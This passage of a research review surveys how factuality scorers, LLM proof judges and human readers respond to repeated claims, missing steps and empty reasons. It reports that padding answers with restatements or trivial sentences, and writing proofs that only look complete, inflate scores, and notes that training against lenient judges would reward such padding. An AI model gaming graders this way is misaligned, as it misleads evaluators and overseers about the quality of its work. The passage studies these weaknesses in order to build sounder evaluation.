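GPT-2 scored far higher when it made only obvious claims than Mistral did when it wrote ordinary biographies. Repetition helped GPT-2 much less, probably because a model has to know at least one true fact before it can repeat it. Repetition also helped little where ordinary answers already scored well. On medical questions, which used a different accuracy measure, Mistral's ordinary answers scored 83.4% and its repetitive ones 87.3%.

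Core works between the splitting and the checking. It chooses which claims should count by solving

$$\text{maximize} \sum_i w_i x_i \quad \text{where } x_i + x_j \le 1 \text{ if claim } i \text{ entails claim } j \text{ or the reverse}$$

Here x is 1 for a claim that Core keeps and 0 for one that it drops. A claim and its paraphrase entail each other, so only one of them can count. The weight w measures how surprising a claim is to someone who knows only obvious things about the subject, such as that the person exists:

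$$w_i = \min_h \left[-\log p(c_i \mid h)\right]$$

where c is the claim and h is one of the obvious statements. A claim with a probability of 0.99 given an obvious statement has a weight of about 0.01, while one with a probability of 0.05 has a weight of about 3. Core also ignores claims that follow directly from the obvious statements.

In another test, Jiang and colleagues changed about half of the supported claims in ordinary biographies into false ones, then added trivial or repetitive sentences. With enough of these sentences, the damaged biographies got higher FActScores than the originals, but they never outscored the originals when Core was used.

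These tests used biographies and other factual texts, and part of the method would work badly on arguments. Core would count "electricity can pass through armor" and "a suit of armor conducts electricity" as one claim, as a detector of near-tautologies should. But it would probably give little weight to "metal conducts electricity" because that is unsurprising. Claims that readers couldn't have guessed make a biography better, but a justification often works by starting from claims they already accept.

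Later work weights claims by how much they matter to the question. *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others* (Wanner, Azzopardi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of someone asking how many planets the solar system has. A long answer that says "nine" and then gives many true details can still score well, because the wrong number is only one claim among many. The researchers took answers to 6,733 questions and made two altered versions of each, one with the key information removed and one with it falsified.

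For questions with a single answer, falsifying the key information only lowered the average FActScore from 82.58% to 76.63%. When the researchers counted only the claims that a language model had labeled vital, the score fell from 72.81% to 48.73%. Removing the key information had almost no effect on either score. For open-ended questions, the score for vital claims was not much more sensitive than the score for all claims, partly because it is less clear which claims are vital in, for example, a biography.

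True details can raise an average score in the same way restatements do. Weighting claims by importance would not be enough to keep repetition from raising the score, because an answer that states its main claim correctly and then paraphrases it four times has five vital claims, all supported. The scoring method would have to merge the paraphrases first, as Core does. Scores for rationales need a similar correction, since vacuous sentences score higher than human-written reasons on both RQ and LAS.

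### LLM judges of proofs

An LLM judge usually reads a whole proof and gives it a grade, so there is no formula for predicting whether restating a claim will raise the grade. Experiments have found that many judges accept proofs that only look complete. Most of these experiments measure leniency toward flawed proofs in general, without separating out the circular ones.

*QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026) collected more than 1,300 proofs that five models wrote for 272 university-level problems. Forty-eight experts spent over 1,000 hours grading them on a scale from 0 to 1, with 0.9 as the pass mark. Seven language models then graded the same proofs.

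The experts passed 67.7% of the proofs. Llama 4 Maverick passed 90.2%, including 74.8% of those the experts had failed. GPT-5.2 Pro, one of the strongest judges, passed 38.0% of the proofs the experts had failed. DeepSeek-V3 came closest to the experts' overall pass rate, at 72.2%, partly because its errors offset each other. It passed 39.6% of the proofs the experts had failed and failed 12.3% of those they had passed.

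The grading guide penalized circular reasoning, which appeared in some proofs. In a graph theory problem, for example, models assumed a one-to-one correspondence that they had to verify. However, the judges' error rates cover every kind of flaw, so they don't show whether judges are better or worse at noticing an assumed result than other flaws, such as a missing case. A stricter guide, which also penalized advanced theorems used without derivation, barely changed GPT-5.2 Pro's correlation with the experts (0.67, compared with 0.69 under the ordinary guide). Two weaker judges seemed to respond to appearance, since their grades correlated slightly with the density of mathematical typesetting.

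Judges can be too lenient or too strict. Llama 4 Maverick scored combinatorics proofs an average of 0.36 higher than experts did, while in complex analysis Grok 4 scored proofs 0.15 lower and DeepSeek-V3 0.14 lower. Experts often accept a proof that leaves out routine steps in a standard integral, but the models marked proofs down for these omissions. Training a model against such a strict judge would reward it for spelling out obvious steps.

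In *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025) looked for ways to make language models more accurate graders. They had experts grade 435 proofs of competition problems from 0 to 7, then tested models with different prompts and materials. The best setup, ProofGrader, gives OpenAI's o3 a reference solution and a marking scheme and takes the median of five grades. Its grades differed from the experts' by 0.93 points on average.

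A marking scheme awards points for specific achievements, such as two points for proving a particular lemma. This should help against restatement, because a proof can earn those points only once. It also helped with o3's general leniency. When o3 had only the problem and the proof, it graded 0.92 points too high on average, and adding the reference solution and marking scheme brought this bias close to zero. The additions made the most difference for weak proofs, which o3 otherwise overgraded by 1.7 points. For strong proofs, they raised o3's grades by 0.8 points.

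ProofGrader still gave some proofs too much credit and others too little. Ma and colleagues examined 50 proofs on which its grading attempts had differed widely from the experts' grades, and found the two errors about equally common (10.8% and 12.2%, respectively). It gave too much credit to proofs that followed the structure of the marking scheme or used sophisticated methods but got a central claim wrong. It gave too little when it counted one flaw twice or required a justification for every small step. Crediting a proof for following the marking scheme is the error closest to rewarding near-tautology, since a proof could mention every item in the scheme without establishing any of them. But the examples they describe involve false claims and broken arguments, not repeated claims.

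### Missing and broken steps

In *C2-Faith*, Mittal and Arike (2026) directly measured how complete solutions appear to language models. They took 450 math solutions in which human labelers had marked every step as correct and useful, and deleted between 10% and 70% of the steps from the middle of each. Three models then rated each solution's completeness from 0 to 4. The reference ratings came from GPT-4.1, which could see the full solution and the deleted steps.

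| Judge | Rating with 10% of middle steps deleted | Rating with 70% deleted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.82 | 2.95 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 3.90 | 3.29 |
| o4-mini | 3.75 | 2.91 |
| Reference | 3.47 | 2.17 |

The judges rated the solutions at about 3 out of 4 even with most of the middle missing. Mittal and Arike suggest that judges treat a text that reads coherently as complete. A near-tautological justification also reads coherently and lacks a reason in the middle, so judges might rate it highly too, but Mittal and Arike didn't test this. The reference ratings are also a weak standard because they come from a language model.

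The same judges were often too suspicious when asked to find an error. Mittal and Arike replaced one step in each solution with a plausible but inconsistent one. The judges reported an error in 88% to 94% of the altered solutions, but also in 40% to 55% of the original, correct ones. A judge can therefore overrate an incomplete solution or reject a sound one, depending on what it is asked. When o4-mini judged single steps, the bad steps it accepted tended to contain fewer mathematical symbols than those it caught, which suggests that errors in ordinary prose are harder to notice.

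Newer models have some of the same difficulties. Ospanov, Feng and colleagues tested 20 models as graders in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (2026). They created 48 flawed solutions by inserting errors with known point deductions into correct solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. The errors included lemmas applied without justification, which is one way to hide the assumption in a circular proof.

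Two experts' grades had an agreement score of 0.76, where 1 is perfect agreement and large differences count more than small ones. With voting over 16 attempts, no model reached 0.70, even when given a reference solution and marking scheme. Without these materials, the best model reached 0.53. On the 0 to 7 scale, Kimi-K2.5's grades were on average 2.15 points too high, Gemini 3 Pro's were 1.38 too high, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash's were 0.62 too low.

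In a more elaborate procedure, the model writes a case for each possible grade, then rates how fair each case is, spending more attempts on the grades that look promising or uncertain. This raised Gemini's agreement with the experts from 0.45 to 0.63 and cut its excess generosity to 0.34 points. Qwen3.5-27B's agreement also rose, from 0.30 to 0.57, but its grades went from 1.81 points too generous to 0.98 points too harsh.

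### How people respond to empty reasons

People sometimes accept an empty reason too, depending on how much is at stake. The best-known experiment is in *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action* (Langer, Blank and Chanowitz, 1978). An experimenter asked to go ahead of people who were about to use a copying machine. Some people heard only the request, some also heard a real reason, that the experimenter was in a rush, and some heard an empty one, "because I have to make copies." Everyone who uses a copying machine has to make copies, so the empty reason only restates the request.

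| Request | No reason | Empty reason | Real reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 60% | 93% | 94% |
| Large | 24% | 24% | 42% |

The empty reason worked as well as the real one for a small favor, but no better than giving no reason for a large one. Langer and colleagues concluded that people often respond to the familiar form of a request that includes a reason, and pay attention to the reason itself when agreeing would inconvenience them. The experiment had only 120 participants, so each percentage comes from between 15 and 25 people. It also measured whether people agreed to a favor, which they can do without believing anything new.

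Folkes (1985) partly replicated the experiment and disputed the conclusion. People agreed less often when the reason was something the experimenter could control, such as not wanting to wait, which suggests they considered the content of the reason even when the favor was small.

When people compare explanations directly, they generally prefer ones that aren't circular. Baum, Danovitch and Keil (2008), in *Children's Sensitivity to Circular Explanations*, found that this preference was weak in children of five and six and strong by age ten. But Hemmatian and Sloman (2018), in *Community Appeal*, found that adults rated an explanation more highly when its label was commonly used in a community, even if the label added no information. The argument that armor conducts electricity because it is "a conductor" relies on such a label.

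*The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (Eiband et al., 2019) applied the copying-machine idea to software. Thirty people used a prototype that recommended meals. One group saw no explanations, another saw real ones, and a third saw "placebic" ones, which looked like explanations but gave no information. The placebic explanations produced about as much trust as the real ones, but with so few participants, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference.

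In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers and colleagues (2025) had people read a model's answers and explanations and estimate how likely each answer was to be correct. Longer explanations made people more confident, even when the extra length did not make the answers more accurate. The added text could have been restatement, irrelevant detail or real reasoning, so the result does not isolate the effect of repetition. People's estimates improved when the explanations expressed the model's own uncertainty.

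What raters are asked to judge seems to affect how readily they accept empty justifications. Sun and colleagues asked raters to choose a text that would explain an answer to someone else, and the raters usually rejected empty ones. Annotators of older entailment data were more lenient, but they mainly judged whether a conclusion followed.

### Restatement, length and apparent completeness

The table sorts the main experiments by what the researchers changed or tested.

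| Feature | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated claims | Higher factual accuracy scores | Jiang and colleagues |
| Repeated critiques | Higher reward in training | *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* |
| Circular steps | Many step graders close to chance | Song and colleagues |
| Empty reasons | More agreement to small favors, no effect on large ones | Langer and colleagues |
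| Tiny extra steps | Higher reward, lower accuracy than other formulas | Rahman and colleagues |
| Longer explanations | More confidence in answers | Steyvers and colleagues |
| Missing steps | High ratings for completeness | Mittal and Arike |
| Flawed proofs of many kinds | Grades often too high, sometimes too low | Gonzalez and colleagues, Ma and colleagues, Ospanov and colleagues |

Only the first four rows directly concern repetition, circularity or empty reasons. None of these experiments adds a restated premise to an otherwise unchanged argument and has an LLM judge or a person rate both versions. Measuring a grader's general leniency is a poor substitute for that test, because a grader can detect one fault and miss a closely related one. In Song and colleagues' tests, ReasonEval-7B scored 61.0 on redundant steps, the best of any open process reward model, but only 50.1 on circular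 ones.
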